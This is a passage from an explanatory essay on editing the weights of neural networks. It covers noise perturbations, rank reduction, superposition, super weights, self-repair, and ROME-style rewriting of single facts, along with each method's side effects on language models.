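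Dufour and colleagues say their results don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights. Voting can't explain the solution densities, since Gan and Isola measured those on one noisy copy at a time. Dufour and colleagues also argue that small noise acts mainly by shifting the output scores in proportion to its size. This approximation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the changes in OLMo-3's most likely token when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, but only 47.2 per cent at 0.004. The density measurements used 0.005. So the critique is convincing about the voting method but leaves the densities partly unexplained.

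### Why training had not already found these gains

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation based on 18 language models. The researchers compared LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, with training a single vector for each layer and adding it to the residual stream. Across 17 tasks, the single vectors averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy, LoRA 74.5, and the unchanged models 62.0. Because the added vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the network already had the ability and needed only a small change to use it.

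On this view, noise improves a task when it happens to supply the push, which should be more likely if the push doesn't have to be exact. Gröger and colleagues tested this on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a simple rule to the input. They measured the tolerance of each trained push, meaning how far they could rotate or rescale it before it lost half its effect. A random search found a noisy copy that improved the behaviour in 17 per cent of the most tolerant quarter of cases and in none of the least tolerant quarter.

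The same search casts doubt on claims of high density for many models. On GSM8K, Gröger and colleagues tested 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, kept the best 20 per model, and tested those on new questions. On average, only about one in five of the selected copies still beat the original, and for six models none did. Most of the selected copies had therefore beaten the original by luck on the questions used to select them.

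Of the three answers to the optimality challenge, value discordance fits best. Pretraining rewarded the network for predicting all kinds of text, whereas the editor wants correct sums. The editor should therefore check whether the network has become worse at other kinds of text. The improvement could equally be called an altered tradeoff, because a network that now only has to do sums no longer has to handle poetry. That description fits the formatting gains well, since the marking program's rules are a new requirement.

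The classification is less certain for models that were further trained as assistants, as most of these were. That training presumably did reward correct sums. If so, the remaining gains look more like lag, a form of incapacity. PPO and GRPO also improved many of the scores, so gradient descent could evidently reach at least some of the gains with more steps. That counts against these models having been stuck at a local optimum.

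Gan and Isola mention a parallel in biology, the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours starting points from which an animal can quickly learn what it needs. A network near many specialists might be a good result of training for the same reason, even if its score on any one task is mediocre.

### Deleting the weak parts of a weight matrix

Random noise improves a model only by chance, whereas an earlier method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), changes the weights deliberately. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) improved some models by removing most of the components of a single weight matrix, with no further training.

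The method begins with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each part measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$ (here a singular value, not a noise level), and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. Truncation keeps the $k$ strongest parts and deletes the rest. For example, if a matrix has four parts with strengths 10, 4, 0.5 and 0.3, keeping the strongest two changes the output by at most 0.5 for any input of length 1. No other matrix built from only two parts has a smaller maximum change.

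Sharma and colleagues then searched for the best cut, varying the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the parts to keep. They tested each cut on a fifth of a task's questions, chose the most accurate one, and reported its score on the rest. On CounterFact, which they used to test recall of the true facts, the best single cut raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent. The model also became more consistent across paraphrases of questions it could already answer. On a task of inferring gender from a short biography, its accuracy rose from 70.9 to 97.5 per cent. On HotPotQA, which requires longer answers, it went from 19.6 to 19.5 per cent. They ran the search separately for every task, so the scores come from differently edited models, and no single model necessarily has all the gains.

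The effect of a cut depends heavily on its location. In GPT-J, cuts to the early feed-forward layers raised the loss on CounterFact, while cuts to the late ones, from about layer 20, lowered it. Cuts to the attention matrices had little effect. Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work on model compression, in which performance eventually worsened as more parts were removed from every matrix.

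Even the cuts that improved GPT-J's answers to certain questions made it slightly worse at predicting its own training text, which is what pretraining had rewarded. Sharma and colleagues found that the model's perplexity on that text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to the first feed-forward matrix. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The rise corresponds to an increase of about 0.04 in the loss, as one would expect from the Taylor argument.

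### What the deleted parts were doing

Sharma and colleagues noticed that when GPT-J got a question wrong and the truncated version got it right, the original answer was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". They suggested that the weak parts removed by truncation contain conflicting answers that outweigh the correct one. Truncation helped most with facts that appeared least often in the training text.

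Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give a more specific account. Given "Madrid is located in", the open model Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After truncation, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. "The" is a valid continuation, and the full model went on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain. Because "the" so often follows "in", a model that expects it will predict ordinary text better.

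Saved copies from Pythia's training show that the model learned to predict "the" within about ten steps and learned the fact much later. To see why, Chen and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by the correct answer, which varied, and half the time by the same meaningless token. The feed-forward layer learned to predict the meaningless token, while attention learned to retrieve the correct answer from earlier in the sequence. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the correct answer with a probability of about 0.98. They also proved that, in a simplified model, the feed-forward layer learns the common pairing in the first step of gradient descent, from far fewer examples than attention would need.

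So pretraining rewarded the deleted association, but a person asking quiz questions doesn't want it, which makes this a fairly clear case of value discordance. If this account is right, truncation should also do harm when the common associations are useful or the prompt has already made the task clear. On GSM8K, truncation raised the small model Phi-3's score from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's score slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3, and lowered the score of an assistant version of Llama 3.1 from 79.7 to 77.0. Chen and colleagues add that the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" is enough to get "Spain" without editing the weights.

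If Sharma and colleagues are right that some of the deleted material is plain noise, the better explanation for that portion is that gradient descent was unable to remove it, since it should have done so. The rise in perplexity suggests that not all of the material is noise, because deleting noise should not make the model worse at predicting its training text. But some of it could still be noise, since perplexity is an average and a cut that removes thousands of parts could easily include both useful and useless ones.

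### Neurons that respond to one class

In the image classifiers that Saphra uses as an example of misleading structure, the improvement came from a change to training itself. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied neurons that respond much more to one class of image than to the others. They measured this with an index,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

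where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else has an index of 0.5. One that responds only to cats has an index of 1.

They then added the average index to the training loss as a penalty, so that training would lower selectivity while the network learned to classify. They trained twenty networks at each penalty strength. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the best penalty cut the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A penalty three times as strong gave no improvement, and even stronger penalties increasingly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR10, an easier set of images, lowering a similar network's selectivity by a factor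 of 2.5 left accuracy unchanged. Rewarding selectivity instead of penalizing it lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

It is hard to say which answer to the challenge this supports, because accuracy on new images would improve in either case. The training loss measures performance on the training images, while the researchers cared about new ones. If the penalty made the network fit the training images slightly worse but new images better, the improvement is a case of value discordance. If the penalty also improved the fit to the training images, ordinary training had been stuck at a local optimum, which is a case of incapacity.

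In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra suggests that selectivity may be vestigial, meaning that it develops early in training but no longer matters to how the finished network works. In the essay in The Gradient, Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine only the final state of a model and ignore how it got there. In the essay's opening example, Europeans thought for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was being a good host, and only an account of how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved shows that the bird has been duped.

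Removing nearly all selectivity lowered accuracy on both sets of images, so a moderate amount seems to be useful, and "vestigial" is probably too strong a word for these neurons. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce too much selectivity, at least in one network on one set of photographs.

Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which deleting selective neurons from a trained classifier made it worse at particular classes, and not always the classes those neurons had responded to. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave the overall score unchanged, so the damage would not have shown up on a general benchmark.

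Saphra makes a similar point about language models in the Quanta Magazine interview. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron might be responsible for French, or it might just interact strongly with many other parts of the network. The model's training history can help distinguish the two. One model trained to fill in missing words developed a particular internal structure, and its grasp of some difficult grammar improved rapidly right afterwards. Someone editing that model who knew this history would have good reason to leave the structure alone.

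## How shared representations spread the effect of an edit

Many facts and skills in a neural network use the same weights, so an edit meant for one also affects others. This overlap causes much of the damage that comes from an edit's method rather than from the change itself. The arithmetic of a single layer is enough to show how this happens.

### A layer as a memory

When we treat a feed-forward layer as a memory, its second weight matrix, $W$, turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. Suppose an editor wants the key $k_*$ to return its old value plus a shift $r$. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this (smallest in the sum of its squared entries) gives

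$$W' = W + \frac{r\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*\cdot k_*}$$

Mathematicians call the added term rank-one, because it responds to only one direction in the input and writes only one direction in the output. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k_*\cdot k}{k_*\cdot k_*}\; r$$

Let the Eiffel Tower's key be $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre's $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1. Their overlap is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, so an edit that shifts the tower's output by $r$ shifts the Louvre's by $0.6r$. The edit doesn't change the output for a subject with the key $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to the tower's.

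Whether the model's answer for the Louvre changes depends on how strongly it favored "Paris" over "Rome" before the edit. Suppose the edit cuts the lead of "Paris" by 10 points for the tower, and therefore by 6 points for the Louvre. If the lead for the Louvre was 5 points, the model now places the Louvre in Rome. If it was 8, the model still answers "Paris" and a locality test records no change, but a second edit like this one would change the answer to "Rome".

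The same overlap also makes an edit generalize. A paraphrase that produces the key $(0.96, 0.28)$ gets 96 per cent of the shift, as the editor wants. Reducing the overlap between keys can therefore also weaken the edit's effect on paraphrases.

Replacing $k_*$ in the update with $u = (1, -0.75)$, so that the edit adds $r\,u^{\top}$ to the matrix, protects the Louvre. The tower still gets the full shift, and the Louvre gets $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. But the subject at $(0, 1)$, which the original edit did not affect, now moves by $-0.75r$. The change to the weights is also 25 per cent larger, and it grows quickly as the protected key gets closer to the edited one. Protecting a subject at $(0.96, 0.28)$ would take a change more than three and a half times the original size. Corrections of this kind can become very large in directions that keys rarely use, which matters when edits accumulate. No choice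 of $u$ can protect both the Louvre and the subject at $(0, 1)$ while giving the tower the full shift, because a two-dimensional space cannot contain three independent keys.

All this is exact for one weight matrix, but later layers don't respond in proportion to the shift. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a steering vector trained to steer a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model well towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A shift of $0.6r$ may therefore have no visible effect on what the model says about the Louvre, or an effect unlike a weaker version of the move to Rome.

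### More features than dimensions

A feature is anything that a network represents, such as the text being in French or the sentence being about a museum. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the features' directions overlap.

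Features interfere much less in large spaces than the example with two dimensions suggests. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so editing one key would move a random other key by less than 2 per cent of $r$. A network can use a very large number of these nearly perpendicular directions as long as few features are active at once, because the small overlaps between many active features would add up to noise. Real keys aren't random, though. Two Paris museums presumably activate similar patterns, and this kind of entanglement lets an edit to one subject affect another. Researchers have also varied it deliberately in a controlled experiment.

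The biological counterpart is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, usually because they all depend on the same protein. In the "Doogie" mice, for example, changing the activity of a single gene affected both memory and sensitivity to pain. Under superposition, two features might share weights merely because the network lacked the capacity to represent them separately, and in that case an editor could not predict the side effect from what the features mean. Evolution can sometimes separate traits that share a gene by duplicating the gene and letting the copies diverge, whereas developers fix a network's size before training starts.

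Researchers disagree about where in a network superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Linsefors argues that the stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, an edit could go through neurons without superposition and still disturb unrelated features once its output reaches the stream.

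### The dispute over clean neurons

Anthropic (2023) described the standard view at the time, that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To get around this problem, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as sums of a few simpler features.

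In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes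 most of the apparent mixing to neurons growing by branching out. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depended on. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

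Other work supports parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, or experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

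The critics have a point that this work is at an early stage. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings are understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number, to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply tests only sparsity, and its author plans a separate labelling study to check the 90 per cent figure.

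Clean neurons would make an edit's side effects easier to predict but wouldn't prevent them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. By their measure the neuron is clean, since it contributes a single concept. But if an editor rewrote its output vector to credit the Gospel to Luke, the neuron would also push the model towards "Luke" when it names the password cracker. An editor who knew what the neuron does could test for that. If neurons combined concepts arbitrarily, the editor would have to test subjects at random.

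A rank-one edit also adds a little of $r$ to the output vector of every neuron that is active in the edited key, in proportion to how active it is. If the key for the Eiffel Tower consists of neurons that each represent only towers, tourism or Paris, each of them now adds a little "Rome" whenever it is active. The damage would then fall mostly on related subjects, which CounterFact's neighbourhood probes test. Under the standard view, some damage should also affect subjects too unrelated to appear in any list of neighbours.

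### Expendable weights and super weights

How far an edit spreads depends on which weights it changes as well as on the overlap between keys, because some weights affect almost everything a model does and others almost nothing. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could prune, or set to zero, 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it, although performance collapsed abruptly beyond a threshold. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) found a similar tolerance in models pruned by 30 to 50 per cent and then trained for a different use.

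In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and it wrote gibberish. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, average accuracy fell only to 69.22 per cent. They found between one and six such "super weights" in each of the models they listed.

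The super weight in Llama-7B is in the second matrix of an early feed-forward layer. It multiplies a large input to produce an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, and that value persists through all the later layers whatever the prompt. Removing the weight changed the model's top completion of "Summer is hot. Winter is" from "cold", at a probability of 81.4 per cent, to "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring the enormous value with the weight still removed recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

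Changing a single value in a vector can affect all the others through normalization, which divides the vector by its typical size before it enters a layer. Qiu proposes in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that a few extreme values rescale all the others in this step. Take a vector with the entries 1, 1, 1 and 100. Its root mean square, a measure of typical size, is about 50, so normalization turns each 1 into 0.02. If an edit reduces the 100 to 1, the root mean square falls to 1. The other three entries, which the edit didn't change, then stay at 1 after normalization, fifty times larger than the values the next layer was trained on.

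Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using coordinates published by Yu and colleagues. In five others, they zeroed the largest weights and saw no effect. These five may still have super weights, since the one in Llama-7B wasn't its largest weight either. In one of the five, Llama-3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in every two million, brought scores on most tasks close to zero (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026, *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*).

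Datta and colleagues chose those weights with a score that combines a weight $\theta_i$ with the slope of the loss $\ell$:

$$-\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much the loss will rise if the weight is set to zero. Removing the weights with the highest scores ruined the models, as the estimate implies. Removing those with the lowest scores also ruined them, although the estimate implies that the loss should have fallen. The slope can apparently help find fragile weights, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change to them.

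After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B sometimes still wrote fluently but reasoned badly. Given a problem in which Greg and three younger siblings share 20 dollars, one damaged copy divided the money by three, leaving out Greg.

Mixture-of-experts models can have the same weakness. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 89.61 to 42.38 per cent. Removing randomly chosen experts made no real difference. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found that zeroing a single weight in each of those three experts stopped a Qwen3 model from writing coherently. Wesel found no such weights in the other mixture-of-experts models tested.

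How serious this damage appears depends on the test:

| Study | What the researchers removed | Test with a severe result | Test with a milder result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Two weights of OLMo-7B | Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 | Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent |
| Su and colleagues | Ten experts of DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 per cent | Perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18 |
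| Wesel | Three weights of a Qwen3 model | Replies in conversation became incoherent | Accuracy on MMLU stayed above chance |

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by giving the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones, even if it gives them all very low probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of existing text, so it can understate damage to long calculations, which can fail because of one bad step. Perplexity exposed the collapse of OLMo-7B but understated that of DeepSeek-R1, so neither kind of test is safe to use alone.

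Super weights also make poor targets for an edit. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they ranked highest in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65 to 26.30 per cent, which is about chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64.18 per cent, though they ran that comparison only once. A method that changes the most important weights may therefore do more harm than one that spreads the change over less important ones.

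### Repair by later layers

Removing part of a network often reduces performance less than that part's contribution would suggest, because later layers adjust to its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally push down the model's leading answer. If removing an earlier layer weakens that answer, the late layers can offset some of the damage by pushing it down less. The compensation surprised the researchers because the model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

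In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour across several model families when they removed individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from normalization, which restored up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Removing a head can make the final vector smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger.

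Self-repair can hide damage from a test. Suppose the right answer gets 6 points from component A and 4 from component B, and B's contribution rises to 7 when an edit destroys A. The total falls only from 10 to 7, so a test measures a loss of 3 even though A contributed 6. The model also depends more on B after the edit, so a later edit that destroys B would remove 7 points instead of 4. Repair also varies between prompts, so a good average can include some prompts on which it failed completely.

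An edit meant to delete a fact can have the opposite problem. It may disable the component that normally supplies the fact, but another component may take over, so the model keeps giving the answer.

Damage can also stay hidden when several parts do the same job. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical neurons in a language model. Masking up to three of them did only mild damage, while masking all four raised perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude. Simple redundancy and active repair would explain this equally well, and in either case testing the neurons one by one would have missed the danger. The number of neurons involved also varies widely between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that masking only five neurons ruined LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both images and text, but that ruining the similar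 InstructBLIP took at least 1,200. Testing every possible group is impractical, since even 100 neurons contain about 3.9 million groups of four.

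## Rewriting a single fact

Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME adds a rank-one term to a single feed-forward matrix, much like the update in the two-key example that changed the Louvre's location along with the tower's. Many later methods build on ROME, including MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once.

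### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. This method runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which stops the network from identifying the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but they restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information about the fact.

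Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve a subject's properties as the network processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

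### Writing the new fact

ROME first computes the key $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower. It generates 50 short random texts, puts the tower's name after each, and averages the chosen layer's neuron activity at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

The next step is to find the value, an output vector that will make the network answer "Rome". The weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts a vector $z$, which replaces the layer's output at that token, to minimize

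$$-\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt about the tower's city, which ROME also places after the random texts, and $p'$ is "Eiffel Tower is a". The second term penalizes changes in how the network continues $p'$, so that it still describes the tower as a landmark. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

ROME then changes the matrix so that the key returns this value:

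$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The columns of $K$ are keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ shows which directions are most common in ordinary text. Of all the changes that give $k_*$ exactly its new value, this one adds the least squared error to the outputs for the sampled keys. Without $C$, the formula reduces to the smallest-change update from the two-key example.

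Suppose the sampled text uses the first of two directions nine times as heavily as the second, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the tower's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without $C$, the edit would pass 60 per cent of the tower's shift to the common key $(1, 0)$ and 80 per cent to the rare key $(0, 1)$. With $C$, it passes about 10 per cent to the common key and 118 per cent to the rare one. ROME therefore protects common subjects partly by shifting rare ones more.

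$C$ plays the same role here as the curvature $H$ in the Taylor argument, and ROME picks the direction that is least disruptive by this measure. But the measure covers only the change in one layer's outputs on a sample of Wikipedia, not what later layers do with those outputs.

In 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each made to a fresh copy, the edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the original 99.9 per cent of the time, and 99.1 per cent of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. The locality score, measured on neighbouring subjects, fell only from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent. Ordinary training of one layer on the new fact succeeded just as often but lowered the locality score to 10.3 per cent.

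The edits also had effects that these scores don't measure. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Nothing in the edit implied that, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will generate plausible new claims that are probably false. The edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change which landmark the model outputs when prompted about Seattle.

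### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits don't work better in the layer where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J. Many appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but ROME could still rewrite those facts by editing within that range. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13.

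They then edited each fact at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because edits averaged above 96 per cent success at every layer except the last, and most of the variance probably comes from failures there. Tracing added about as little for paraphrases, for neighbouring subjects, and for edits meant to erase a fact instead of replacing it.

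Tracing may still suggest a reasonable default layer, since Meng and colleagues found that edits to middle layers work best on average, but it doesn't help with a particular fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, which is plausible because the contributions add up in the residual stream. If so, ROME may not remove the old fact. Paris would remain in the other layers and could still influence any answer where the edit doesn't fully override them.

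### Implied facts

Editing one fact often fails to update the other facts that follow from it. Cohen and colleagues tested this only with edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The weight-editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent across all their tests, depending on the model and the set of facts.

Edited models handled other names for the same subject well, scoring at least 86.8 per cent. They did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for popular subjects. When ROME edited GPT-J, the model got 53.8 per cent of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. More facts depend on a popular subject, so more of them need updating after an edit.

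When an edit failed to correct an implied fact, it had usually still changed the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 such failures of ROME on LLaMA, an open model with seven billion parameters, and found the old answer in only 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent the model avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and in 34.5 per cent it gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

On LLaMA, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 29 points higher than ROME, averaged over the three sets of facts. LLaMA could evidently draw many of these conclusions when the prompt included the fact.

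### Other facts about the same subject

ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone. Questions about the Eiffel Tower's city and its architect both contain that name, so they produce nearly the same key and retrieve the altered value. Only the penalty on "Eiffel Tower is a" protects the tower's other properties.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured how often an edited model rates the edit's new answer as more likely than the correct one on a question where the new answer doesn't belong. In the tower example, this would happen if the model were asked who designed the tower and gave "Rome" a higher probability than the architect's name.

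| Model | Same subject, other question: before edit | After ROME | Other subject, same question: before edit | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 57.4% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 50.9% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 67.3% | 13.8% | 18.4% |

CounterFact's neighbourhood probes repeat the same question for other subjects, where ROME does little harm. This largely explains how ROME can score so well on locality while damaging most of the model's answers about the tower itself. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal space, and two questions about one subject are an extreme case of such correlation.

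Part of this damage comes from the large step size that most methods in this family copy from ROME when they search for the new value. Ye and colleagues found that it produces vectors far longer than the network's normal ones, and that the vectors stay outside the normal range even after the usual shortening. Reducing MEMIT's step size from 0.5 to 0.01 corrected this. In their tests on Llama, that change alone reduced the unwanted answers more than a published method designed to prevent them.

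### Representation shattering

An edit can also distort how a network represents a whole set of related things. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this in an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings that each contain all the entities in a different random order. For each ring, the facts state which entity lies one, two, three or four steps away in either direction, making 24 relations in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts until it recalled 93 to 99 per cent of them, depending on the ring. Its internal vectors for the entities had also formed rings.

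They then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity further along. Moving the answer one step lowered recall of other facts by about 2 percentage points, two steps by about 67, and three steps by about 75. Recall fell about as much for facts on the other two rings, which the edit did not involve.

To measure the distortion, they recorded the distances between all pairs of entities in a table, $D$ before the edit and $D_*$ after it, and computed

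$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D\rVert_F}{\lVert D\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if the changes are as large as the original distances. It averaged about 1.8 for edits of one step and about 28 for edits of four.

An edit with $R$ near 1.8 therefore did almost no harm, so $R$ must include changes that don't matter much. For example, tripling every vector's length would give an $R$ of 2 without changing the ring's shape. Nishi and colleagues consider the link between distortion and lost accuracy compelling but don't claim to have proved that one causes the other. A larger edit could increase the distortion and also reduce accuracy.

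A milder version of this effect appeared in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. Researchers taught the model false facts, such as that August, not September, comes eight months after January. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning benchmark. The experiment used 36 edits with MEMIT, so it doesn't show that one false fact about the months would damage a large model.

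### Collapse after one edit

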